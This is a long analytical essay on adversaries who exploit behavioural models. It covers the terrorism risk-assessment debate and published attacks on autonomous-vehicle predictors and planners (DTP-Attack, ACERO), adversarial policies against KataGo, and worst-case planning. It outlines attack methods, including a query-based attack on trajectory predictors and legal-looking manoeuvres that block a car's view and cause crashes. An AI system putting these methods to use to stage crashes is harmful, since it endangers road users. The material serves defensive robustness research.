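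How easily an attacker can make repeated attempts depends on the consequences of failure. An intruder caught by a patrol may not get a second chance, and Chakrabarti and Strauss note that terrorists can't safely test whether a bomb will pass a baggage search, because they would have to bring one. A driver who brakes hard without causing a crash can usually drive on and try again with another car.

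Randomization also can't help when every available response fails, as when a car is boxed in on all sides.

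## Whether deliberate acts can be given probabilities

A robot that allows for hostile strangers needs some idea of what they will do, which probabilities would be a convenient way to express. The debate among risk analysts about whether anyone can assign such probabilities has mainly concerned terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government began to assess the risk of further attacks with methods engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Critics objected that terrorists, unlike reactors, decide what to do.

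### Chance and strategy call for different defenses

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection, assuming that damage falls linearly with spending. If chance decides which site suffers, the best policy is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect. If an adversary decides, the best policy is to spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

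Suppose that two sites have 100 each to lose. A defender has ten units of protection, and each unit saves 10 at the site that receives it. A storm will strike one of the sites, and the probability that it strikes site 1 is 0.9. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the defender puts x units on site 1 and the rest on site 2, the expected loss is

$$0.9\,(100 - 10x) + 0.1\,(10x) = 90 - 8x$$

Each unit that the defender moves to site 1 lowers the expected loss by 8, so the expected loss is lowest with all ten there. But an adversary who sees this defense will strike site 2 and destroy everything in it.

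| Units on site 1 and site 2 | Expected loss from the storm | Loss if an adversary picks the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 9 and 1 | 18 | 90 |
| 5 and 5 | 50 | 50 |

The middle row divides the units in proportion to the probabilities. Golany and colleagues note that this is common practice but matches neither of their solutions.

Site 2 is the better target whenever site 1 has more than five units, and site 1 is better whenever it has fewer, so the adversary needs no special interest in site 2 to attack it. Even if 90% of past attacks had hit site 1, that record would not help predict the next attack once the defender had acted on it.

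### The argument over bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents by risk using an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, such as the target and the disease agent, and the model multiplied the probabilities along each path through the tree.

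DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review this work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) questioned, among other things, how DHS had modeled terrorists' behavior. According to a draft that DHS (2008) quoted in its reply, the reviewers thought the probability of an adversary's action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

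Five of the reviewers explained their objection in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the same method before the September 11 attacks. The experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant.

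This argument is weaker than it looks, because any one detailed scenario is improbable, and a risk assessment adds up many of them. Multiplying the probabilities of an attacker's choices gives the wrong answer when experts judge each choice separately, because one planner makes them all to fit together. If a target, a weapon and a date each have a probability of 1 in 100, treating them as independent gives one in a million. But once the planner has chosen the target, that choice may almost determine the weapon and date, and the true probability would then be closer to 1 in 100.

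DHS replied that its experts had already allowed for the terrorists' objectives and reasoning when estimating the probabilities. That may be true, but a single probability doesn't show how terrorists would respond to a new defense. DHS was more persuasive about the reviewers' proposed alternatives, which calculate the terrorists' best action. It argued that these methods assume terrorists know which attack would do the most damage, when even the government's own models can't always predict this for a biological attack. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect.

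Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defended the use of probabilities in a technical note that DHS attached to its reply. They concede that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part of a terrorism risk assessment, but argue that comparisons are easier. For instance, many people would judge an attack with radioactive material more likely than one with a nuclear bomb because it is easier to carry out. They also polled seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic methods are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods, not replace probabilities. The poll supports the general approach but is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, which some of the seven may not have known. Ezell and von Winterfeldt then answered Parnell and colleagues in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (2009), which appeared in the same journal as the commentary.

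Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, give the fullest defense of assigning probabilities to deliberate acts. They measure risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the consequences. All probabilities, they argue, are conditional on what we know. They see no fundamental difference between an engineer's probability that a valve will fail, which reflects what the engineer knows about the valve, and an analyst's probability that a group will attack, which reflects what the analyst knows about the group. Defenses can change what terrorists do, but the analyst can reassess the probabilities afterwards. The technical note gives the example of protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, which would deter terrorists from using those missiles.

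This seems right as an account of what a probability is. A person can have a degree of belief about a deliberate act. In the two-site example, an analyst who estimated the probability of each attack separately for every possible defense would find a strike on site 2 nearly certain whenever site 1 has more than five units, and would recommend the even split. But the analyst would get this probability from the attacker's options, not from the record of past attacks.

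### Estimates that alter behavior

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject the comparison with machines. Gerald Brown was one of the National Research Council reviewers. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers act on what they know at the time of the attack.
2. They may know things that the defender doesn't.
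3. They may also know the defender's estimates, or see the defenses that follow from them.
4. Therefore, the defender's estimates can be badly wrong about what attackers will do, even if they are the best possible estimates from the defender's information.

An estimate of which attacks are likely can become wrong because the attacker reacts to it. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so picks the third. The attacks at the top of the list will not happen, whatever order the defender chooses.

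An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who doesn't know which attack would work may copy the defender's judgment and try the one the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The defender's ranking would then predict the attack equally well whether it came from experts or a random number generator.

Another problem is that the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait, which the formula of Ezell and colleagues leaves out. Suppose that each day an attack's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so that it averages 50%. An attacker who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time, after waiting about ten days. One who accepts any day with at least a 50% chance will succeed 75% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but Brown and Cox describe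 this kind of attacker.

These attackers are possible, but Brown and Cox don't show how common they are. In a second paper, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), they reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. A counterexample does refute the claim that the same method always works for people and machines, but a defender deciding how far to trust a particular estimate still needs to know what the likely attackers can find out.

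### Attackers who do their own research

Brown and Cox's main example doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the defender's estimates. The attacker can carry out one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the defenses, reducing the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

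Plan B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a conventional analysis recommends guarding against it. But suppose the attacker can investigate plan B beforehand and learn whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise, the attacker switches to plan A, which still has a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is

$$\text{guarding against B: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

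$$\text{splitting: } 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

Keeping the defender's analysis secret wouldn't help, because the attacker learns only about plan B. Terrorists who take trial flights to test passenger screening are doing this kind of research.

The best defense depends on what the attacker can investigate. Brown and Cox give the attack probabilities for three cases, and the expected deaths follow from their figures:

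| What the attacker can learn | Probability of plan A | Probability of plan B | Deaths if the defender guards against B | Deaths if the defender splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (choosing A if both will) | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for the range of attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows. They recommend choosing the defense whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. Of the two defenses in the table, that is splitting, which results in at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with as many as 342,000 for guarding against B.

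They also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat, because an attacker who can test both plans sometimes finds that neither would work and gives up. On their figures, this happens 28% of the time, but the attacker succeeds the other 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who learns nothing decisive.

A defender could instead put a probability on the attacker's research. If the attacker can test plan B with probability r and otherwise learns nothing decisive, guarding against B saves 540,000 lives whatever r is, while splitting saves 480,000 + 96,000r. Splitting is better if r is above 62.5%. Ordinary probability theory can therefore handle the example, as Ezell and colleagues would expect, provided that the defender has some basis for r. Brown and Cox accept that defenders can model what an attacker might learn, and urge them to do it. Their disagreement with Ezell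 and colleagues is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests, and is mostly about what to do when defenders have no good basis for a number such as r.

Past frequencies may not supply one. Brown and Cox give an invented record of attacks by two groups, elite and ordinary:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
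| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups, and looks weak overall only because elite attackers have seldom tried it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen defenses against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. If the new defenses drove everyone to B and each group's success rate with B stayed the same, overall success would rise from 29% to 49%. The defender's frequencies were accurate, but they described how attackers behaved under the old defenses.

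Brown and Cox also cite research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which found that expert forecasts of what other countries and their leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, countered by citing a US military program for forecasting crises that required 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox reply by citing an evaluation of that program, which found that very simple models could come close to the target, partly by predicting that current conditions would continue. A model that always made that prediction would miss every new conflict.

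### Deriving probabilities from the attacker's decision

Some analysts calculate the probability of each attack from the attacker's goals instead of asking experts for it directly. An early example, *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* (Paté-Cornell and Guikema, 2002), made the probability of each type of attack proportional to its expected value for the terrorists. If their only two options are worth 60 and 40 to them, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. Like the noisily rational model, this method gives some probability to every option.

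In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who wants the most valuable outcome would choose the attack worth 60 every time. Paté-Cornell and Guikema anticipated this objection and explain that spreading probability across the attacks partly represents the analyst's uncertainty about what the terrorists value. But dividing the probability in proportion to value is an arbitrary way to represent that uncertainty.

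Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, introduced as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, represents this uncertainty explicitly. The analyst assumes that the attacker will choose the best available option, but is unsure what the attacker wants and believes. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, give a simple case in which an attacker sees whether a target has a defense and then decides whether to attack:

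1. Score the outcomes for the attacker: 0 for a failed attack, 1 for a successful one, and u for not attacking.
2. Let π be the attacker's own estimate of the chance of success. An attack is then worth π on average, so the attacker goes ahead if π is greater than u.
3. Describe the uncertainty about u and π with probability distributions.
4. Calculate the probability that u is less than π. This is the probability of an attack.

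In the example, u averages one third, and low values are more likely than high ones. The defense lowers the attacker's estimate of success from a range of 50–100% to one of 10–40%, which reduces the probability of an attack from 92% to 43%.

This probability is an output of the analysis, as the National Research Council reviewers wanted, and it changes with the defense. It also depends on the attacker's own estimate of success, so the attacker doesn't have to know the true consequences. But the calculation is only as accurate as the assumptions about u. If the analyst believed the attacker had little to lose and so put u below 0.1, the calculated probability of an attack would be 100% with or without the defense.

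Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that breaking a judgment into simpler parts gives more precise estimates. They note that Tetlock's later work with Dan Gardner credits this approach with much of the success of unusually accurate forecasters. Their own simulation is much weaker evidence. It gives direct judgments of the attack probability a variance of 0.056 and the derived ones a variance of about 0.00002. But they calculated each derived probability from 10,000 random draws, and sampling error alone gives a probability near two thirds a variance of

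$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00002$$

The small variance therefore comes from the number of draws. It does not measure how well anyone understands the attacker.

The problem is harder when the attacker can't see the defense and has to predict it. The defender then has to estimate what the attacker expects, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, or at least that both sides estimate them from a common starting point. Rios and Rios Insua consider that unrealistic for terrorists, who try to hide this information. In their method, the defender continues this reasoning as far as the available information allows, then uses a probability distribution that expresses ignorance and checks how much the result depends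 on that distribution.

They illustrate this with a decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the terrorist can reason through the defender's choice. Otherwise, the terrorist simply expects marshals about three quarters of the time. The simulated probability of a hijacking attempt is 84% for the first kind of terrorist and 39% for the second, or 75% overall. Using marshals then scores 74.0 on the defender's utility scale, and not using them scores 45.9.

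The 75% figure is uncertain, but the decision doesn't depend closely on it. If p is the probability of an attempt, their figures give a score of 80 − 8p with marshals and 100 − 72p without them, so marshals are better whenever p is above about 31%. A rough probability can therefore be enough when the same option stays better over a wide range of probabilities.

### Which premises hold for a car facing a stranger

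Most people on the road, such as a driver braking for a deer, don't know what an automated car predicts and would have no reason to act on it if they did. For them, Ezell and colleagues' comparison with machines holds well enough, and the car can use past traffic to estimate how likely they are to act in a given way. The main exceptions are people who change their behavior because the car is automated, such as pedestrians who expect it to yield.

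Brown and Cox's premises do apply to a hostile driver. This driver acts on what is visible at that moment, including the gap left by the car behind, and can wait until that gap is short. The driver can also brake lightly and watch how the car behind responds. The driver doesn't need to read that car's estimates, because the gap already reflects them.

Much of the knowledge that Brown and Cox's attacker has and the defender lacks is about which plans will work. The car can often calculate this as well as a hostile driver can, which gives it an advantage over a government trying to anticipate terrorists. In the earlier braking example, the leader's chance of causing a crash, π, is close to 1 at a gap of 10.5 m and 0 at 21.1 m. A leader who wants a crash is therefore likely to brake hard at the short gap, whatever ordinary drivers do. DHS's objection that attackers may not know what would do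 the most damage is weak for an attack this obvious.

Ezell and colleagues advise reassessing probabilities whenever the defenses change, which is harder for a car than for DHS. DHS planned to repeat its assessment every two years, but a car changes its speed and position continuously, and a hostile driver can respond within a second. The car would have to calculate how an adversary would respond to each plan before choosing one. Otherwise, it may make the same mistake as the defender who put everything on site 1. For example, a car passing between a cyclist and a pedestrian has a fixed amount of room to divide between them. If its model predicts that the cyclist is much more likely to swerve, the car will pass closer to the pedestrian, who can then step into its path.

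Adversarial risk analysis also needs information about the attacker's goals. Governments may have intelligence reports on a terrorist group, but a car can usually observe another driver for only a few seconds, so it needs an estimate of how common hostile drivers are. A company with a large fleet can estimate this by counting incidents, which gives it more data than DHS had on bioterrorism. It could then combine that rate with a worst-case assumption about what a hostile driver does.

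However, the rate can change quickly. If one man was behind the Denver incidents, as police believe, much of the city's rate depended on his decisions. The rate could fall sharply if he stopped, or rise if others copied him.

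## Experiments with agents that behave unusually on purpose

To study how much harm a skilled hostile driver could do, researchers have built artificial adversaries, mostly in simulation, that try to make a car or a game-playing program fail. Incident counts can show how common hostile drivers are, but they don't measure this potential harm. A successful attack doesn't always depend on an action to which the system's behavioral model assigned a low probability. The adversary may have blocked a camera or triggered a software bug, and engineers can fix those problems without changing how the system handles rare actions.

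### Small departures from a learned driver model

Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, asked how far a human driver would have to depart from an automated car's model of the driver before the two cars collided. The automated car models the driver as maximizing a reward R, a weighted sum of five features: heading, speed, and the distances to the road's edges, the middle of the lane and other vehicles. The weights are fitted to recorded driving using the noisily rational model with β = 1. When the car plans, however, it predicts only the driver's best sequence of actions, u*, and does not use the probabilities of the others.

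A real driver's reward may differ from R. If it never differs by more than η, then, as Sadigh and colleagues prove, the driver might choose any sequence u for which

$$R(u) > R(u^*) - 2\eta$$

To see why, add η to the reward of sequence u and subtract η from the reward of every other sequence. If u started less than 2η behind the best sequence, it is now the best. A program therefore only has to search the sequences within 2η of the best for the one that is worst for the car. This search took a quarter of a second on average.

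They tried this in two simulated scenarios, a lane change and an intersection. There were no collisions in either scenario when the driver followed R exactly. The search found collisions once η reached 0.11 in the lane change and 0.025 at the intersection. To estimate how large η might be in practice, they asked a person to choose between two trajectories 100 times and used the answers to set η at 0.1, with a stated confidence level of 0.74. At that value, the car was safe in the lane change but not at the intersection.

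These thresholds imply that the harmful actions were not rare under the model. Under the noisily rational model, u's probability density relative to the most likely sequence is exp(R(u) − R(u*)), which is always more than exp(−2η). The harmful sequence therefore had at least 80% of the peak density in the lane change and 95% at the intersection. If the model were a bell-shaped distribution over just two quantities, such as steering and acceleration, 80% of the drivers drawn from it would choose actions with less than 80% of the peak density. The planner was vulnerable because it treated one predicted sequence as certain. A planner that used the whole distribution would probably have left more room.

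The search also used more information than a driver would have, including the car's planner, its learned reward and both starting positions. It tested the driver's actions against one fixed plan, so the results may overstate the danger to a car that replans at every step. But Sadigh and colleagues suspect that the search sometimes got stuck on suboptimal solutions at the intersection. If so, even smaller departures might cause a collision there.

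The method can test whether ordinary variation between drivers could make a planner fail. It is harder to apply to deliberate adversaries, because someone who wants a crash may have a reward nothing like R, and a person's preferences between trajectories don't limit how different that reward can be. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough departure from R can usually cause a failure.

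### Misleading pasts and unexpected futures

Many current predictors are neural networks that take a vehicle's recent path x and return a distribution p(y | x) over its future path y. An adversary can choose a past x that makes the prediction wrong and then carry on normally, or drive normally at first and then choose a future y to which the predictor assigned low probability.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, tested misleading pasts on two predictors, Grip++ and Trajectron++, using recorded traffic. Their attacker can't see inside the predictor. It submits an altered past and learns only whether the prediction has moved far enough from the vehicle's true future, for example by an average of 2 m to one side or 3 m forward or back. The attack works as follows:

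1. Try random changes to the vehicle's past until one fools the predictor.
2. Take a small sideways step, which changes the altered past but keeps it about as far from the real one.
3. Take a small step toward the real past.
4. Accept only steps that still fool the predictor, use smaller steps when they fail, and repeat.

The result is a path very close to the real one that still produces a false prediction. In one example, the distance from the real path fell from 9.48 m to 1.20 m within 24 queries. Li and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per scene and counted an attack as successful only if a real vehicle could drive the altered path. Attacks succeeded 76–81% of the time against predictors without a map, and 41% of the time against a version of Trajectron++ that used one. On their measure, the altered paths differed from the real ones by no more than 0.45 m. When the attacks aimed only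 to make predictions worse, average errors grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

In these tests, the vehicle's future comes from the recording, so the attacker does nothing unusual after the prediction. The altered past makes an ordinary future look improbable, as when a car continues straight ahead after the predictor has come to expect a left turn. Li and colleagues suggest that such a false prediction could make an automated car in the next lane brake hard. They didn't simulate that car's response, so their figures measure prediction errors, not crashes. The attack also relies on yes-or-no answers that a driver on the road couldn't get directly from the predictor, but could get from a copy of it.

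Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) let the attacker alter both the past and the future. They used 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator, each across the path of an oncoming automated car going straight at constant speed. Trajectron++ was given 1.2 seconds of each approach and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. It made this prediction at a moment when the oncoming car could only just stop before the intersection. This attacker knew much more than Li and colleagues' attacker because it had the predictor's gradients, which show how each small change to the path would alter the prediction.

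Their results also show why some earlier attacks looked so powerful. Those attacks moved the recorded positions directly, without checking that a car could drive the new path. The table gives results for attacks meant to maximize the average prediction error:

| What the attacker alters | Average prediction error | Average acceleration required |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.0 m | 53 m/s² |
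| Acceleration and steering | 1.0 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future kept close to the original turn | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity, far beyond what an ordinary car can do. Restricting the attacker to realistic driving removed three quarters of the error. When the driver also had to complete roughly the original turn, the error was only about twice the normal one.

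Schumann and colleagues then tried a more dangerous attack, which searches for a future in which the attacker hits the oncoming car and a past that makes the predictor forecast the usual turn. With realistic driving, 72% of these futures ended in a collision. On average, only 1.8% of the futures the predictor generated did, compared with 1.5% for the original turns. Averaged over all scenes, a collision was about 40 times as likely under attack as the predictor forecast.

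Of these driving experiments, this one comes closest to exploitation by acting improbably. The attacker's past path differed from the original by less than 0.1 m on average, even where the two were farthest apart, so misleading the predictor seems to contribute little to the attack. The attack mostly consists of approaching normally and then taking a slightly different line. Someone without the gradients might do nearly as well, though Schumann and colleagues didn't test this. The attack didn't require extreme driving either. The attacker could change the car's acceleration by at most 2 m/s², which moves a car about 1.4 m in 1.2 seconds, and could adjust the steering slightly.

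The 72% is a rate of conflicting paths, not crashes, because the oncoming car never brakes or steers in this experiment. An average of 1.8% is also not extremely low, and in some scenes the predicted risk may have been high enough to make a cautious planner slow down. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the sensors of automated vehicles, warn that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee that the whole vehicle will cause harm, because later stages of processing may correct or ignore the error.

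If engineers add misleading pasts to the training data, the predictor may learn what vehicles with such pasts do next. This defense works less well against attacks that use unexpected futures, because an attacker's approach can be identical to an ordinary driver's. If nearly everyone who approaches that way completes the turn safely, an accurate predictor should give a collision a low probability.

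### A hostile car that obeys traffic law

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Song, Ozmen and colleagues attacked two complete driving systems: openpilot, which assists a human driver, and Autoware, which is designed to drive by itself. Their program, ACERO, controls a car near the automated one in a simulator and looks for maneuvers that make the automated car break a safety rule.

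ACERO's car must obey signals and speed limits, drive on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid hitting anyone. It may use no more than 60% of the available throttle, braking or steering. Song and colleagues chose this limit partly to rule out brake-checking, so the search excludes the attack in the earlier braking example.

ACERO chooses each movement by trying a set of possible commands in simulation, measuring how close each one brings the victim to breaking the rule, and returning the simulation to its earlier state after each trial. It then carries out the most damaging command that its constraints allow. The attacker is assumed to know which software the victim runs and to be able to measure the victim's speed and relative position. A real driver can't undo a maneuver to try another, but an attacker could find a damaging one in a simulator and repeat it on the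 road.

In 7,000 simulated runs, ACERO found 341 successful attacks: 219 in 2,000 runs against openpilot (11%) and 122 in 5,000 runs against Autoware (2.4%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Song and colleagues tested the systems on different safety rules. Of the 341 attacks, 73.3% ended with the victim hitting another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a fixed object. In most of the others, the victim left its lane without hitting anything.

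Many of the attacks used similar paths, so Song and colleagues sorted them into 28 groups and looked for the cause of each:

| Cause | Groups against openpilot | Groups against Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker blocked the victim's view | 7 | 6 |
| The victim misperceived or mispredicted something | 6 | 4 |
| The planning software made an error | 0 | 5 |

In their lead example, an openpilot car follows the attacker's car at 36 km/h toward a curve. The attacker brakes, which brings the cars closer together, then speeds up and turns right. This blocks openpilot's view of the curve for about a second. Because openpilot keeps only a short history of camera images, it fails to recognize the curve, drives straight onto the sidewalk and hits a concrete wall. A human driver would probably have seen the curve beforehand and remembered it. The attack exploits openpilot's short memory and has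 little to do with predicting people.

Another case does involve a wrong prediction. The attacker pretends to change lanes in front of an Autoware car and then steers away, just before a stopped police car. Autoware first predicts that the attacker will turn right, then confuses the two vehicles and applies that prediction to the police car. It drives into the police car because it predicts that the car will move out of the way. The failure comes from this mix-up rather than from improbable behavior by the police car, which stood still throughout.

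Three of the five groups of planning errors were easier to fix because they came from badly chosen settings. In one case, Autoware failed to respond to a vehicle braking ahead because a setting that controls deceleration was zero by default. When Song and colleagues raised it to 3 and repeated the attack, the car avoided the crash.

ACERO is strong evidence that a hostile driver can cause crashes while appearing to drive legally. It is much weaker evidence about behavioral models, because Song and colleagues don't report how probable the attacker's movements were under any such model. The attacks worked only about a quarter of the time when the researchers added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands to imitate a human driver. The simulated victims also had no automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some of the collisions.

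When Song and colleagues removed the constraints for 100 further test cases, the attacker's car hit the victim 24 times in car following and 27 times when cutting in. They don't count these crashes as successful attacks, because the attacker's car is damaged and its driver may be held responsible. But those consequences might not deter someone who stages a crash for insurance money.

### Weak players that beat strong programs

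Game-playing programs give clearer evidence that an opponent can win by being unusual. Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), trained opponents against fixed programs that controlled humanoid figures in simulated sports. The opponents often won without playing the sport well, by moving in ways that made the other program play badly. Researchers still use the method for comparison, as in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), which examines a problem with adversaries in cooperative games. Such an adversary can lower the score by sabotaging its own team, which reveals little about its partner's weaknesses.

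In the best-known example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponents won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 97% when it looked ahead far enough to play at a superhuman level. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But they lose to human amateurs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes them as tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than playing Go expertly.

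KataGo learned mainly through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Its own style of play therefore determines which positions it learns about. Let d(s) be how often position s occurs in training. Training then reduces roughly

$$\sum_s d(s) \times (\text{error in judging } s)^2$$

A position that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to this sum, even if the program misjudges it completely. Strong players avoid moves that look bad to them, so positions that follow such moves remain rare. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that self-play searches for the most robust strategies, not every way to beat a given opponent.

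Suppose, for illustration, that a position arises only after five unusual moves by one player, each with a 1% chance in self-play. The whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so it would probably never occur in 100 million training games. An opponent who chooses all five moves can reach the position in every game, as long as the program gives its usual replies. The program's network rates the position as winning, so nothing leads the program to change those replies. Looking ahead helps only if the program searches far enough to find the mistake. Otherwise, the same faulty network evaluates the positions at the end of the search.

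Self-play thus has a similar effect to fitting a behavioral model to traffic, except that the program learns from its own habits instead of from recorded drivers. KataGo loses because it misjudges rare positions, so a program that judged every position correctly would not have this weakness. But the follower in the braking example stays vulnerable even if it predicts ordinary drivers perfectly.

The attacker needs a copy of KataGo to train against, but keeping other programs secret would offer limited protection. The trained opponents beat other superhuman Go programs they had never played, which suggests that programs that learn in similar ways neglect similar positions. Human experts also learned to win consistently with the same strategy.

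An obvious defense is to add the attacker's games to the training data, so that the neglected positions become common. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way. The training raises d(s) for positions the known attack reaches, but a new opponent can look for related positions that are still rare.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites an announcement that KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". Cyclic groups are ring-shaped chains of stones, which the best-known attack exploits. The paper also cites ResTNet, a proposed defense that changes the design of the neural network. Resistance to a known attack is useful, but it shows only that one way of beating the program no longer works. Training a new opponent against the repaired program is a stronger test.

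A proof that a defense works could cover opponents that nobody has trained yet. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites PATROL, a method presented as a provable defense against adversarial policies in two-player games. But if such a proof covers only opponents that stay close to normal play, one that departs further can still win.

### Gaps in the evidence

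None of these driving experiments put a hostile driver on a real road or test track. Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025), who continue the research behind ACERO in *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, leave closed-track tests with human drivers performing the hostile maneuvers to future work, though they consider such tests essential for checking simulation results. They also say that, to their knowledge, developers of automated vehicles don't test for malicious physical interactions. Some developers may do so, since companies don't publish all their tests, but outsiders seem to have little evidence to examine.

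These experiments also did not test the most advanced systems on the road. Li and colleagues' 2026 attack targets predictors published in 2019 and 2020, and Song and colleagues tested open-source software. Companies such as Waymo now train on far more data. Larger models may be harder to mislead about a vehicle's past, but there is less reason to expect them to predict an attack by someone who approaches normally, for the same reason that retraining helps little against unexpected futures.

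A more serious gap is that none of the driving attacks described here targets a planner with a formal guarantee. They show that predictors and driving software can fail, but they don't test whether a proved limit on the probability of harm holds when someone tries to exceed it. The closest test is the simplified version of Hu and colleagues' highway crossing, where the car failed only when the opponent could violate the proof's assumption.

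A direct experiment would run a planner with a proved limit δ against three kinds of traffic. Drivers sampled from the behavioral model would show whether the proof holds under its own assumptions. An adversary restricted to fairly probable actions would reveal weaknesses like the one Sadigh and colleagues found. An adversary free to take any physically possible action would show how much additional harm comes from acting improbably. The experimenters would also need to record the probability the model assigned to each harmful action, which most of the driving studies leave out.

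## Worst-case treatment and what it costs

A planner can prepare for every action that another agent could physically take. An adversary then gains nothing by choosing one that is improbable under the behavioral model. But the planner loses time and space because it also guards against actions that almost nobody will take. How much it loses depends on whether it allows for its own later reactions, and on how people respond to a machine that always gives way.

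### The full reachable set

The simplest worst-case method accepts only paths that stay outside the other agent's full reachable set at every moment. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 m after three seconds. If the pedestrian stands at the edge of a street 7 m wide, that leaves 1 m free on the far side, which is too narrow for a car. A second pedestrian on the opposite sidewalk could reach that last metre too. The car could not plan to be between them in three seconds, even if both were waiting for a bus.

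Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that a plan to avoid everywhere a pedestrian could reach is more cautious than necessary, because it ignores that the car will see where the pedestrian goes and can respond. Engineers usually limit this excess caution by looking only a short time ahead and recomputing the reachable positions often, but safety then depends on the planner finding a new path quickly enough.

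### The safety game

A less restrictive method treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the other agent tries to cause a collision and the car tries to avoid one. The car may respond to each of its opponent's moves. Leung and colleagues calculate the set of states from which the car would lose:

$$\mathcal{A}(T) = \{\,x : \exists\, u_H\ \ \forall\, u_R,\ \text{a collision occurs within time } T\,\}$$

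Here x describes the two vehicles' relative positions and speeds, u_H is a strategy for the human driver and u_R is one for the automated car. From any state outside the set, the car can avoid a collision for that length of time, whatever the human does.

The pedestrian example shows how much this helps. Suppose that the pedestrian stands a distance d from the car's path and can step straight into it at speed w. The car travels at speed v, responds after ρ seconds and then brakes at b. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is far away, the car can stop in time. If the car is already very close, its front will pass before the pedestrian arrives. The pedestrian can force a collision only from distances between these two cases, and there are none if the car's stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers while the pedestrian is reaching its path:

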